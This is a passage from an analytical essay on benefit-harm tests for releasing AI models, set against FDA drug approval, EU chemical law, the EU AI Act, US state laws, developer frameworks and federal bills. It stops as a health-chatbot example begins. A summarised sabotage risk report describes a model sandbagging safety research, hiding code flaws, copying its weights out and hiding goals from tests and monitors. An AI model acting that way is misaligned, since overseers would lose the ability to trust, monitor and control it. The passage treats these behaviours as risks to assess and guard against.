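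A fixed balance suits copyright better than privacy. Authors mostly lose income, which money can replace, and a publisher usually controls the website where it would post a reservation. The harm to data subjects varies far more, from nothing to a violent former partner finding someone's new town. Many data subjects also have no control over the pages that mention them. If a newspaper reports on a woman's illness, only the newspaper can keep the article out of a training set by adding a reservation to its site. The copyright exception takes no account of the woman's interests, so she has to rely on the GDPR.

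## Approval by weighing benefits and harms: medicines and chemicals

Authorities assess whether medicines and certain hazardous chemicals do more good than harm, and a company generally needs a favourable assessment before it may sell a new product. A company training an AI model can comply with the GDPR and copyright law throughout without anyone assessing the finished model in this way. Approving a model for deployment would involve the same kind of decision.

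### How the FDA weighs a drug

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves a new drug only if it is safe and effective for the use described on its label. To prove effectiveness, the company needs "substantial evidence", usually from clinical trials. Safety can't mean that the drug never hurts anyone, because every drug can have adverse effects. Under the FDA's *Benefit-Risk Assessment for New Drug and Biological Products* (2023), a drug is safe if its benefits outweigh its risks. Reviewers consider four topics:

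- Condition: how severe the disease is and how it affects patients' lives.
- Existing treatments: how well they work, what harm they do and which patients they fail.
- Benefit: how large the drug's effect is, how long it lasts and how much it matters to patients.
- Risk and its management: how severe, likely and reversible the side effects are, and whether warnings or restrictions on prescribing could reduce them.

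For each topic, reviewers write down the evidence and its gaps, then their conclusions and reasons. The condition and the existing treatments largely determine how much risk reviewers will tolerate. A drug that destroys the liver of one patient in 500 might be acceptable for an otherwise untreatable cancer, but not for hay fever.

The FDA decides by a judgment it calls "qualitative, subjective", not by a formula. Companies may submit calculations that combine benefits and risks, but these only inform the decision.

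The company bears the burden of proof, and its application must explain why the drug's benefits exceed its risks. Doubt therefore counts against the company, whereas in Alexy's cannabis example doubt about the predicted harm counted in favour of the people whom the law restricted. The FDA accepts more uncertainty when a disease is serious and has no good treatment, but it still requires substantial evidence that the drug works, even if desperate patients are willing to take the risk.

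The FDA weighs benefits and risks for all intended patients together, so it may refuse a drug that some of them would want to take. It can often avoid this by approving a lower dose or by limiting approval to a group that benefits more. It also considers harm to people who are not patients, such as those who get hold of someone else's opioid painkillers and misuse them.

Requiring proof before sale causes harm that is easy to overlook, because nobody can name the patients whom an unavailable drug would have saved. *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe*, an essay against pre-approval of AI models, gives the example of propranolol, a heart drug. The FDA first approved it in 1968, three years after it became available in Europe, but did not approve it for high blood pressure and angina until 1978. The essay cites estimates that delays to this and related drugs led to thousands of deaths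 a year. These estimates depend on assumptions about how many people would have taken the drugs, but they are a good reason to count delay as a harm.

### Natalizumab leaves the market and returns

Natalizumab, sold as Tysabri, treats relapsing multiple sclerosis, a disease in which the immune system attacks the brain and spinal cord. The FDA approved it in November 2004. In February 2005 its manufacturer, Biogen Idec, withdrew it because three patients in clinical trials had developed progressive multifocal leukoencephalopathy (PML), a viral brain infection that usually kills or severely disables. Two of the three died, according to California Healthline's *FDA Approves Restricted Return of Tysabri*. The FDA also put the drug's trials on hold.

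Natalizumab substantially benefited patients with relapsing multiple sclerosis. In *A randomized, placebo-controlled trial of natalizumab for relapsing multiple sclerosis*, Polman, O'Connor, Havrdova and colleagues (2006) randomly assigned 627 patients to the drug and 315 to a placebo. Over two years, 17% of the patients on natalizumab had a lasting increase in disability, compared with 29% of those on the placebo. The drug also reduced relapses in the first year by 68%.

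A trial of this size can easily miss a rare side effect. If a drug gives one patient in 1,000 a brain infection, the chance of seeing no case among 627 patients is about 53%.

In 2006, Yousry and colleagues re-examined people who had taken natalizumab in trials and estimated the rate of PML at one in 1,000. In a letter to the *New England Journal of Medicine*, the neurologist Richard Tenser compared this risk with the drug's benefit, which he put at between 6% and 12%. The upper figure matches the difference between 29% and 17%. At these rates, if 1,000 patients took the drug for two years, between 60 and 120 of them would avoid lasting deterioration and about one would get PML.

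Nobody could have done this calculation when the company withdrew the drug, because the three known cases might have been the first of many. If the re-examination had raised the total to 30, the rate would have been about one in 100, or ten infections for every 60 to 120 patients spared. According to the FDA's *Questions and Answers on Natalizumab (marketed as Tysabri)* (2006), the re-examination confirmed that there were no additional cases, and the FDA let a trial resume in February 2006.

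In June 2006 the FDA allowed the drug back on the market for a smaller group of patients. It was now meant for those who had not improved enough on other treatments or could not tolerate them, and who therefore had more to lose without it. They had to take it without other drugs that alter the immune system, because the combination might raise the risk of infection. PML still had no known treatment, and doctors could not predict who would get it. FDAnews (2006) reports that the agency acknowledged there would be more deaths.

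The drug returned under a compulsory programme called TOUCH. Only registered doctors could prescribe it and only registered centres could infuse it. The centres had to go through a checklist with the patient before each infusion. The FDA's *TYSABRI Risk Minimization Action Plan* required doctors to decide every six months whether each patient should continue, and required the company to report confirmed PML cases within 15 days. The company also had to follow every treated patient in the United States.

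This monitoring mattered because the early estimate was too low for longer treatment. Three cases among roughly 3,000 people are compatible with a true rate of about 0.2 to 3 per 1,000. By June 2015 there were 566 confirmed cases worldwide, and *Neuroimaging of Natalizumab Complications in Multiple Sclerosis* gives an overall risk of 3.96 per 1,000.

By then doctors could also tell which patients were at higher risk. *Monoclonal Antibodies in the Treatment of Relapsing Multiple Sclerosis* puts the risk of PML at 0.07 per 1,000 for people without antibodies to the virus that causes it. For people with antibodies, it is 17 per 1,000 over six years, or 27 if they had previously taken drugs that suppress the immune system. Treatment for more than two years also raises the risk. A doctor can now use a blood test to weigh benefit and harm for an individual patient, which the FDA could not do in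 2006.

The FDA made the decision, but the evidence was not fully independent because it relied largely on data that Biogen Idec and its partner Elan had paid for. The two companies managed the programme and had also funded the re-examination, as Washington University School of Medicine's *Anti-inflammatory drug's potentially deadly side effect found to be rare* (2006) discloses.

The people at risk also stood to benefit, as in building M5A, and here each patient could decide whether to accept the infusion. Someone harmed by the misuse of an AI model may never have used it, so a user's consent would not be enough to justify the risk.

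### Chemicals and the missing alternative

The EU's chemicals regulation, REACH, makes the lack of alternatives a separate condition for some authorisations. Companies need an authorisation from the European Commission to use certain "substances of very high concern". They get it if they show that they adequately control the risk. If scientists cannot identify a safe level of exposure, the company must instead show that the socio-economic benefits outweigh the risk and that no suitable alternative exists. These two conditions correspond respectively to the balance and necessity steps of proportionality. The FDA also considers existing treatments, but their existence does not automatically rule out a new drug.

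In 2013 the company DCC Maastricht applied to sell two lead chromate pigments, one yellow and one red, for six uses, including road markings and metal paint. The pigments are bright and durable, but they can cause cancer and damage fertility or unborn children. The consultation produced evidence that substitutes were already on the market, and one member state had banned lead chromates in road markings 20 years earlier. The Commission still authorised all six uses in 2016, on condition that buyers used the pigments only where nothing else performed well enough. It also required buyers to report by mid-2017 on whether alternatives existed.

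Sweden challenged the authorisation, and the EU's General Court annulled it in 2019. The CJEU upheld the annulment in *Commission v Sweden* (2021), holding that the Commission could not authorise the pigments before establishing whether alternatives existed. The condition about performance did not make the authorisation lawful, because it only repeated what the law already required. The Commission did not need absolute certainty that no alternative existed, but its remaining doubt was more than negligible.

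The Commission also argued that it had deliberately decided to accept no loss of performance, so weaker substitutes did not count. The CJEU replied that such a standard would be unlawful, because REACH aims to replace dangerous substances and the standard would prevent almost all replacements. If a law on AI releases used the GDPR's "just as effectively" standard, a developer could reject a safer model because it scored two points lower on a test. Under the REACH approach, the developer would have to explain why its users could not manage with the lower score.

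In the *Commission Implementing Decision of 17.3.2022 refusing an authorisation* (2022), the Commission reconsidered the pigments and refused the four remaining uses. It now accepted that a product that performed somewhat worse could still count as a substitute, unless the applicant showed that it and its customers could not adapt with reasonable effort. The applicant had not dispelled the doubts about alternatives, so the Commission found it unnecessary to weigh the benefits against the risk.

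The company could meanwhile continue selling the pigments, because REACH lets existing uses continue while a timely application is pending. An immediate annulment would have removed the 2016 authorisation's limits on quantity, so the CJEU kept the authorisation in force until the new decision. In 2023, the court annulled another authorisation, for chromium trioxide, as Agence Europe's *EU Court of Justice annuls authorisation for use of chromium trioxide* reports. The court gave the European Commission a year to replace that authorisation, but the Commission missed the deadline.

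Whether a product can be sold while regulators decide can therefore matter as much as the test itself. A new drug stays off the market while the FDA deliberates, which pushes the company to produce evidence. The maker of an existing chemical can profit from delay because the chemical stays on sale. AI models currently reach the market much as chemicals did before REACH, since a developer can usually release one unless someone intervenes.

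### What a released AI model has and lacks

Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI?*, examine whether this kind of approval could work for the most advanced AI models. They define it as mandatory testing combined with a regulator's power to refuse, and they identify conditions that make it workable in medicine, some of which AI meets only partly.

Medicine has outcomes that people can measure. Neurologists can rate disability on a standard scale and count cases of PML. AI developers can measure how often a model answers correctly or refuses a dangerous request, but these figures are only indirectly related to the model's effects after release. Carpenter and Ezell point out that there is no clear measure of the risk an AI system poses, partly because people can use one system for so many things.

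Trials are possible for particular uses of a model. A hospital could give a diagnostic assistant to a random half of its doctors and compare the results. Nobody can do this for a general release, because there is no comparable society without the model. Developers rely heavily on red teaming, in which testers try to make the model misbehave. Testers tend to look for dangers they have already imagined, as banks did before 2008, when their stress tests did not include a severe enough fall in house prices. A model may also behave better during tests than after release.

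These gaps might shrink if approval depended on closing them. The AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) cites the legal scholar Amy Kapczynski, who argues that we knew little about how drugs worked until a regulator gave companies a reason to find out. This is a strong argument for requiring tests of harms that tests can reveal, but such a requirement would not help much with harms that nobody has thought to test for, or that are too rare to appear before millions of people use the model.

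Comparable past cases are also scarcer for AI. When a new drug strains the liver, reviewers can draw on decades of experience with other drugs that did the same. Earlier AI models provide some guidance, but a more capable model may create new dangers. Users can also change a model after approval by training it further or connecting it to new tools. Reports about one version may then be of little use in judging another, whereas reports about a drug come from thousands of patients who took the same molecule.

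Current AI law generally leaves the decision to release a model with its developer rather than an outside body, even where it requires a risk assessment. An American executive order of June 2026 says it creates no "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models, according to Built In's *Trump's AI Oversight Executive Order, Explained*. Third Way's *Check Before Launch* proposes compulsory vetting, either by the government's AI testing centre or by private auditors.

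The US government nevertheless stopped a release that same month. On 12 June it ordered the AI company Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to two models, Claude Fable 5 and the more powerful Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic then disabled both models for all customers, according to Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026). It restored access to Fable on 1 July, after the government relaxed the controls (Bove, *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, 2026).

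Londoño (2026), in *The White House's Approach to Frontier AI*, objects that "no one knows what made them too dangerous to release", or what would make them safe enough. Londoño, who writes for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, also opposes FDA-style approval of AI, but he concedes that the FDA follows an established process and decides on technical grounds tied to specific risks. With natalizumab, outsiders could see the estimated infection rate, the new restrictions and the reasons for them. Fable returned with new guardrails after private negotiations, and the public had no comparable account of how the balance of benefits and harms had changed.

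The episode does show that a company can withdraw a model quickly when it runs the model on its own servers. Knowing when to withdraw it is harder. Even the FDA struggles to get evidence after approval. Carpenter and Ezell cite a study of drugs approved in 2008, which found that five years later companies had fulfilled only 26 of 85 commitments to do further research. An AI developer can log how people use its model, but it has no equivalent of a doctor who examines every user twice a year.

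If a developer publishes a model's weights, no authority can withdraw the model by recalling every copy, because anyone who has downloaded the weights can keep using and copying them. Even a model that its developer can switch off may already have caused irreversible harm.

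## What present AI rules say about benefits at release

FDA reviewers must weigh a new drug's benefits against its risks before anyone may sell it in the United States. AI rules mostly require developers to study a model's risks, and few require anyone to decide whether its benefits justify those risks. The rules also differ in who decides whether to release a model and what evidence that decision requires.

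### High-risk systems under the EU AI Act

The AI Act bans some practices outright. Among the systems it allows, it sets the strictest rules for "high-risk" ones, such as those used for hiring, credit scoring or sorting emergency calls. Article 9 requires the provider, the company that puts the system on the market, to identify foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights and reduce them as far as technically feasible. The remaining risk must be "judged to be acceptable", but the article does not define "acceptable" or mention benefits.

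Suppose a program ranks emergency calls by urgency. In 100,000 calls, it wrongly ranks 50 serious ones as minor, while human dispatchers make that mistake 80 times. If the provider may count benefits, the 30 mistakes avoided make the remaining 50 easier to accept. If only the residual risk matters, the provider has to decide whether 50 errors are tolerable without comparing them to the dispatchers' 80.

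The wording slightly favours the second reading, because EU law on medical devices requires risks to be acceptable "when weighed against the benefits to the patient" and Article 9 has no such phrase. But it would be odd to reject a program for making 50 errors and go back to dispatchers who make 80. Courts have not had to decide, because the duty does not apply yet. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws cover.

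For most listed uses, the provider checks its own compliance. It must test the system against metrics and probabilistic thresholds that it defined beforehand. The maker of the emergency-call program would choose its own maximum error rate, but it would have to do so before testing, so it could not decide afterward that whatever rate it got was acceptable.

Benefits count openly in one exception. Under Article 46, a national authority may temporarily allow a high-risk system onto the market before the usual assessment is complete, for exceptional reasons such as protecting people's lives and health. The authority makes this decision instead of the provider.

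Article 27 of the EU AI Act requires some users of high-risk systems to carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment before first use. This duty applies mainly to public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and companies that use AI for credit scoring or for pricing life and health insurance. They must describe whom the system will affect, how it could harm them, who will supervise it and what happens if something goes wrong, then notify an authority of the results. Article 27 does not require them to show that the benefits outweigh the harm, which is the last step of a proportionality test. A private insurer could therefore complete the assessment, find serious risks and go ahead without breaching the article, though a public body would still have to respect proportionality under the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights.

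### General-purpose models and the Code of Practice

A different set of duties covers the most capable general-purpose models, which the AI Act calls models with systemic risk. The Act presumes that a model is in this group if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations. Article 55 requires the developer to evaluate the model, assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft, but it sets no test that a model must pass before release. These duties have applied since August 2025, and the July amendment did not postpone them.

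The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025) is a voluntary document that companies can follow to show compliance with the EU AI Act. A company that signs it must say in advance how it will decide whether each systemic risk is acceptable. It must define measurable risk tiers, mainly in terms of what a model can do, and leave a safety margin for errors in its tests. It may go ahead with development or release only if it finds the risks acceptable. Otherwise it must add safeguards, restrict the model or keep it off the market.

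This works more like a risk threshold than a balancing test, because the Code does not list a model's benefits among the criteria. However, each company defines its own tiers. A company that expects great benefits could choose more permissive tiers without mentioning those benefits, and outsiders would find it hard to tell.

The Code also lets a developer skip some outside evaluation if its new model is at least as safe as an earlier one whose risks it has already assessed. The developer must know the earlier model well, which usually means that the model is its own. It can therefore rarely use a rival's release of a dangerous model to justify releasing one itself.

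The European Commission can check the company's judgment afterwards. Since August 2026 it has been able to enforce these duties with fines, and it can require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. It may demand mitigation only after its own evaluation raises a "serious and substantiated concern" about systemic risk, but it doesn't need proof that a disaster is imminent.

### California and New York

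California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large AI developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must explain how the company identifies and reduces catastrophic risks, and how it uses that work when deciding whether to release a model. The law defines a catastrophic risk as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. This threshold is far below the mass death or societal collapse the term usually suggests.

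SB 53 does not set a level of risk above which a release is forbidden. When Anthropic endorsed the bill, it pointed out that companies would be publicly accountable for the commitments in their frameworks or face monetary penalties. A company may therefore weigh benefits against risk if its framework allows this, but it has to keep to any strict limit the framework sets. This gives a cautious legal department a reason to prefer vague commitments, because they are harder to break.

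New York's RAISE Act originally went further. The version that the legislature passed in June 2025 prohibited releasing a model if doing so would create "an unreasonable risk of critical harm". It defined critical harm as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. American negligence law usually calls a risk unreasonable if it outweighs the conduct's usefulness. A New York court could therefore have let a developer argue that its model's benefits justified some risk, so the prohibition might have worked as a balancing test.

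The governor signed the act on the understanding that lawmakers would bring it closer to California's, and the final amendments removed the prohibition. From January 2027, developers in New York will mainly have to publish and follow a framework and report safety incidents within 72 hours. Neither state's law now gives judges a standard for deciding when a model is too dangerous to release.

### What the companies' frameworks allow

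Since both states hold developers to their own frameworks, any rule about benefits or competitors has to come from these documents.

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework requires safeguards before releasing a model with "High" capability, such as one that could help a novice make a known biological weapon. The safeguards must sufficiently minimise the risk of severe harm, meaning thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. An internal group advises the company's leadership, which decides which remaining risks to accept. The framework has no formula for weighing benefits against these risks.

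Under its rules, OpenAI may lower its own requirements if another developer releases a comparably dangerous model without comparable safeguards. It must first confirm that this has happened and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

The reasoning is that a terrorist who can already use one unprotected model gains little from a second. This may be true when the decision is made, but if the first company later repairs or withdraws its model, the second becomes the terrorist's best option and the added risk is no longer small.

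Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, revised in September 2025, defines capability levels at which a model could cause severe harm. When a model reaches one, the company prepares a safety case, a written argument that safeguards have reduced the risk to a manageable level, and an internal body decides whether the argument is good enough. Like OpenAI's framework, it requires an assessment of the remaining risk but no comparable assessment of the benefits.

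Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy has changed the most. Earlier versions committed the company not to train or release models beyond certain capabilities until it had adequate safeguards, though a footnote allowed it to relax those safeguards if a less careful rival reached the same capabilities first. Version 3, published in February 2026, dropped the general commitment to stop unilaterally. Anthropic argued that if careful developers paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace of development. The policy now distinguishes what Anthropic will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do.

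The company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, discusses benefits more openly than any of these frameworks do. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) argues that not building AI would deprive humanity of its benefits or leave the technology to authoritarian powers, while building it too fast would be reckless. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), he objects to asking whether the benefits are worth the risks as if the risks were fixed, because developers can reduce them. He also thinks a careful company can make the overall risk lower than it would be without that company.

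He is right that a developer should compare several ways of building a model, as well as the option of not building it. The necessity step of proportionality requires the same comparison. The comparison with a world without Anthropic is harder to use in a decision about one model, because it depends on guesses about what competitors would have done. Any company that considers itself more careful than its rivals can make the same argument.

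### A published risk report

Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report: Claude Opus 4.6* (February 2026) is an example of the evidence behind a release. It covers the risk that the model could contribute to a catastrophe through actions nobody asked for. For instance, the model might deliberately do poor work on safety research, hide a flaw in a company's code or copy its own weights to an outside computer.

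In the report, Anthropic gave three reasons for concluding that the risk was "very low but not negligible". Its tests had not found consistent dangerous goals in the model. If the tests had missed such goals, the model would have struggled to pursue them over a long task without anyone noticing. Monitoring and ordinary security might still have stopped the damage if it had managed to do so.

This is useful evidence about the size of the risk, but deciding whether a "very low" risk is acceptable requires a threshold to compare it with or a benefit to weigh against it. The layers may also be less independent than they look, because a model that was good at hiding its goals during tests would probably also be good at hiding its actions from monitors.

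### The FRONTIER Act's benefit test

Of these documents, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) most plainly lets benefits offset risk. Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced the bill in July with four colleagues, according to the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026). LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists the bill as pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee.

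Under the bill, a developer has reduced catastrophic risk enough if the model's anticipated benefits outweigh the remaining risk, considering the probability and size of both. The bill uses California's threshold of 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. A model with a one-in-10,000 chance of contributing to 100,000 deaths has an expected toll of ten deaths, so it would easily pass if doctors were likely to save 200 lives with it.

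The bill sets no maximum risk, so a large enough benefit can justify almost any danger. It also has no separate necessity step. If a slightly weaker version of the model could save 195 of the 200 lives with a tenth of the risk, both versions would pass, and the definition would not require the developer to choose the safer one.

Under the test, information that a model provides does not count towards catastrophic risk if people can already find it in a substantially similar form somewhere other than in another foundation model. A developer could defend weapon-making instructions by showing that a public textbook already gives them, but not by showing that a rival's chatbot does.

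Outside organisations would apply the test. Every developer with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would have to hire a government-licensed verifier. The verifier would have access to unredacted records and staff, and would report at least every six months. It would have to be independent of the AI industry, and it could lose its licence if models it had verified turned out to fail the test. Verifiers would propose their own methods for measuring risk, subject to government approval, but the rules don't specify how they should estimate benefits.

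The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) calls the test the benchmark for these assessments, but a developer does not have to pass it to release a model. The developer must respond to the verifier's recommendations. The penalties in that part of the bill are for failing to hire a verifier, give it access or file reports, not for releasing a model whose risks outweigh its benefits. If such a model also poses an imminent catastrophic risk, the verifier must inform the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours.

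The Secretary could then suspend the model by an emergency order. A provisional order lasts up to 45 days and takes effect as soon as the developer receives it. The developer can ask for a hearing, where the Secretary must show that "adequate evidence" supports the order. A final order requires written findings, lasts 90 days and can be renewed only after a new finding. A court may overturn it if it is arbitrary or unlawful. The Secretary has to find only an imminent catastrophic risk, so benefits play no formal part at this stage.

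The federal government could restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk only through these orders. The Secretary would have to publish final orders, with some redactions, which would partly answer Londoño's complaint about the unexplained suspension of Claude Fable 5 in June.

The bill would also stop states from imposing their own duties on safety disclosure, outside audits and incident reporting. The sponsors' summary names California's and New York's laws as targets. An earlier draft, the Great American AI Act, had a broader ban on state laws. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called that draft the best federal framework on frontier AI safety yet proposed, but thought the ban made it harmful on balance.

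Other proposals in Congress rely on government testing. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal want an evaluation programme in the Department of Energy to assess AI risks and inform federal oversight, as Raw Story's *Clueless Capitol Hill jolted as latest tech development deemed too dangerous* (2026) reports. A draft from Senator Marsha Blackburn's office includes a similar programme and an "obligation to participate". A duty to take part in tests does not specify how good the results must be or whether benefits can make up for bad ones. In September, Gold's *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (2026) reported that a planned bill by Senators Amy Klobuchar, Ted Cruz and John Thune was the only one with a chance of passing before 2027.

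### Anthropic's draft bill

In June 2026 Anthropic called for a law that would let the government block or delay releases that pose catastrophic risks (Quartz, 2026). In October Politico published a confidential draft bill that the company had been circulating in Congress. *Draft bill tied to Anthropic would let courts halt AI models* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the 37-page draft does not name Anthropic, but that Anthony Cimino, the company's head of federal affairs, has confirmed that it puts the company's ideas into legislative language.

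The draft covers models trained with more than 10^25 operations. This threshold is a tenth of the FRONTIER Act's, so the draft would cover more models. Outside evaluators would assess the models every 180 days. These evaluators would only have to register, and Hashim (2026) objects in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that they could certify themselves. Bullock expects evaluators to compete by offering the least demanding audit at the lowest price.

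The Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court to block a model. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the risk must be foreseeable and imminent, exceed the thresholds for deaths and damage in California's law, and come from a bioweapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. The court could suspend the model for an initial 45 days.

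The judge would decide every question "without deference" to the department or the evaluators. The judge would also have to consider the harm that blocking the model would do to the developer, its users and the public, so lost benefits would count against a suspension. According to Hashim, Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objects that the draft does not tell the court to consider the harm of leaving the model available.

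That objection is slightly too strong, because the court would already have found an imminent risk to more than 50 people or of more than $1 billion in damage, and would be unlikely to ignore that finding when it considered the developer's losses. But a court that has to list only the losses from acting may still hesitate longer than one that has to weigh them against the risk.

### Who has to prove what

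The rules also differ in who loses if the evidence is unclear.

| | Who must prove it | What they must prove | What happens in the meantime |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR | The company | A legitimate interest, necessity and a favourable balance | The company can usually go ahead until an authority or court intervenes |
| FRONTIER Act | The Secretary of Commerce | An imminent catastrophic risk, with adequate evidence | The order applies immediately |
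| Anthropic's draft | The Commerce Department, in court | A foreseeable and imminent risk above the thresholds | The model stays available unless the court orders otherwise |

Suppose one test suggests that a model could help an amateur grow a dangerous virus, and another suggests it could not. If the developer had the burden of proof, as a controller does under the GDPR, it would have to resolve the contradiction or withhold the model. Under Anthropic's draft, the government would have to resolve it, and if it could not, the developer could keep selling the model.

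The GDPR's burden is weaker in practice than in the law's text, because a company can start training without anyone's permission. If someone challenges the company, however, it has to justify its use of personal data. It loses if it can't show that it needed the data, even if nobody has proved harm.

The difference depends partly on whose action the law treats as the interference. Under the GDPR, the company is interfering with people's rights and has to justify it. In a dispute about a suspension, the government is interfering with the company's business, and courts normally expect governments to justify that. A law could instead treat the release of a dangerous model as something the developer does to everyone else and require the developer to justify it, which is the approach drug law already takes.

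Cimino defends the draft by arguing that the power to halt a model is substantial and needs safeguards against abuse. He also accepts that the standard for using the power must not be so high that the government never uses it. The June order against Anthropic's own models gives some support to his argument for safeguards. But he adds that the draft would leave the government's national security powers and export controls intact, so it might not prevent a similar order.

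Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, quotes this defence and rejects it. He thinks weighing harms against benefits suits ordinary dangers such as workplace accidents, but some mistakes with frontier AI can't be undone. He wants the government to suspend a model first and argue afterwards. He adds that even workplace safety law, which Cimino cites as a comparison, lets officials get an urgent restraining order from a court without prior notice.

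Mowshowitz also points out that an evaluator chosen by the developer would probably be the government's only source of information from inside the company. The GDPR places the burden of proof on the party that knows most about the processing, whereas Anthropic's draft places it on a department that would have to prove that a model it did not build is dangerous, mostly with evidence from evaluators the developer had chosen and paid. The FRONTIER Act also makes the government prove its case, but it lets officials see the verifiers' unredacted reports and order an extra assessment at any time.

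## The test adapted to a deployment decision, with a worked example

Under the FRONTIER Act's definition, a developer would only have to show that a model's benefits outweigh its remaining risks. A release test modelled on the GDPR's legitimate-interest test would be harder to pass, because the developer would also have to show that the benefits are real and that no safer way of releasing the model would achieve them. Legal scholars have proposed several similar tests, which differ in who would apply them and how much arithmetic they involve.

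### What legal scholars have proposed

Malgieri and Pasquale (2023), in *Licensing high-risk artificial intelligence*, build on the GDPR's burden of proof by treating an automated decision as unlawful until the company behind it justifies it. They want to extend that presumption to the sale of high-risk AI. A provider would need a public licence, and to get one it would have to prove that its system is secure, accurate, non-discriminatory, correctable and appropriate for its purpose. The public could read the justification or a summary of it.

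Malgieri and Pasquale argue for deciding beforehand partly because a late ban can also hurt people. In 2023 Italy's data protection authority blocked Replika, a companion chatbot. They think the authority was right, but many users depended on the chatbot and were distressed to lose it. By then, either banning the product or leaving it available would have harmed someone.

*Foundations for Risk Assessment of AI in Protecting Fundamental Rights* (Ferrigno, Rotolo and colleagues, 2025) sets out a two-step assessment. The assessor first estimates how likely and how severe the harm is, then weighs it against the benefits. An application is suitable if its benefits significantly outweigh the harm, and unsuitable if the reverse is true. The assessment doesn't settle cases where neither significantly outweighs the other. Malgieri and Pasquale's burden of proof would decide those cases against the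 developer. Approval under Ferrigno and colleagues' assessment is provisional, and new data showing that a system is biased can overturn it.

In *AI Risk Assessment*, Novelli, Casolari and colleagues apply Alexy's weight formula to the risk categories of the EU AI Act. Their example is a program that predicts whether a defendant will reoffend. Banning it would sacrifice any safety it might bring. They score this loss at 16 for intensity and give safety an abstract weight of 4. They score the competing principle, that people answer only for their own guilt, at 4 on both measures. The formula then gives W = (16 × 4) / (4 × 4) = 4.

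A W of 4 would make the ban disproportionate under Alexy's rule. Novelli and colleagues still accept the ban because they treat any value from 1 to 4 as proportionate. They borrow this tolerance from British safety law, under which a precaution may cost more than its benefits are worth as long as the cost is not "grossly disproportionate". Favouring caution in this way is reasonable, but they chose the limit of 4 themselves, and a limit of 3 would reverse the result. They also leave out Alexy's variable for the reliability of the evidence, which can decide a case about a model that nobody has used yet.

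Almada and Petit (2025), in *The EU AI Act*, warn that combining product safety law with fundamental rights can fail if lawmakers ignore the structural differences between the two traditions. A very important difference here is that a product can be safe enough on average, while a right belongs to each person separately. A model that helps twenty people for every one it harms may satisfy a safety engineer and still leave the person it harms with a complaint.

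### Six questions before a release

Adapted to a release, the steps of the legitimate-interest test become six questions:

1. What specific benefit will the model bring, and to whom?
2. What evidence shows that it will bring this benefit?
3. Would a safer design, narrower access or a later date do?
4. How severe and how likely are the harms, and who bears them?
5. Which safeguards beyond those the law requires could reduce them?
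6. Has the developer published its reasoning, and who can review it?

Under the GDPR, a controller's interest can be purely commercial. For the first question in the adapted test, the benefit should be what users and other people gain, because a company's profit gives strangers no reason to accept a danger. The benefit should also be specific enough to measure, such as "helping people recognise when they need a doctor" rather than the speculative "transforming healthcare".

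A developer needs to answer the second question separately because a model can do well on medical exam questions without improving patients' health. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) argues that proportionality requires evidence about the proposed use, including whether it offers benefits over existing practice.

That comparison is easy to get wrong, because people notice the harm a model does more readily than the good. Lehner and Yeo (2025), in *When is using AI the rational choice?*, illustrate this with invented figures for doctors who use AI to look for cancer. The AI raises the share of cancers they detect from 72.5% to 80%. A review discovers 80% of the cancers a doctor misses because of the AI, but only 1% of the cancers she finds because of it come to light as the AI's successes, since nobody investigates a correct diagnosis. In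 their calculation, the AI more than doubles the value of the medical outcomes, but blame and lawsuits leave the clinic about 16% worse off than without it, so the clinic would have good reason to reject a tool that helps its patients.

For the third question, the developer has to compare several options. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) lists deployment, delay, restriction and additional mitigation. Restriction might mean having the model decline certain questions, or letting only doctors use it.

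The EDPB already distinguishes people in the training data from users. The assessment of harms also needs to cover a third group, people who are neither but whom the model affects.

Written reasons already exist in a limited form. Under its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic publishes risk reports that give its reasoning on whether the benefits of training or releasing its models justify the risks. It redacts some details and aims to have independent outsiders review the reports. Anthropic still makes the judgment, so a reviewer who disagrees can criticise a release but cannot stop it.

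The developer also has to reopen a published decision when the product changes. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) recommends retesting the affected parts after any material change to the training data, the training methods, the architecture, the tools a model can use or the way the developer releases it.

### A health-advice model

Suppose a company has built a chatbot that gives health advice and expects 10 million users in its first year. All the figures in this example are invented. The full version answers any health question. A restricted version refers users to a doctor or nurse when they ask whether to change the dose of a prescribed drug or how ill a baby is.

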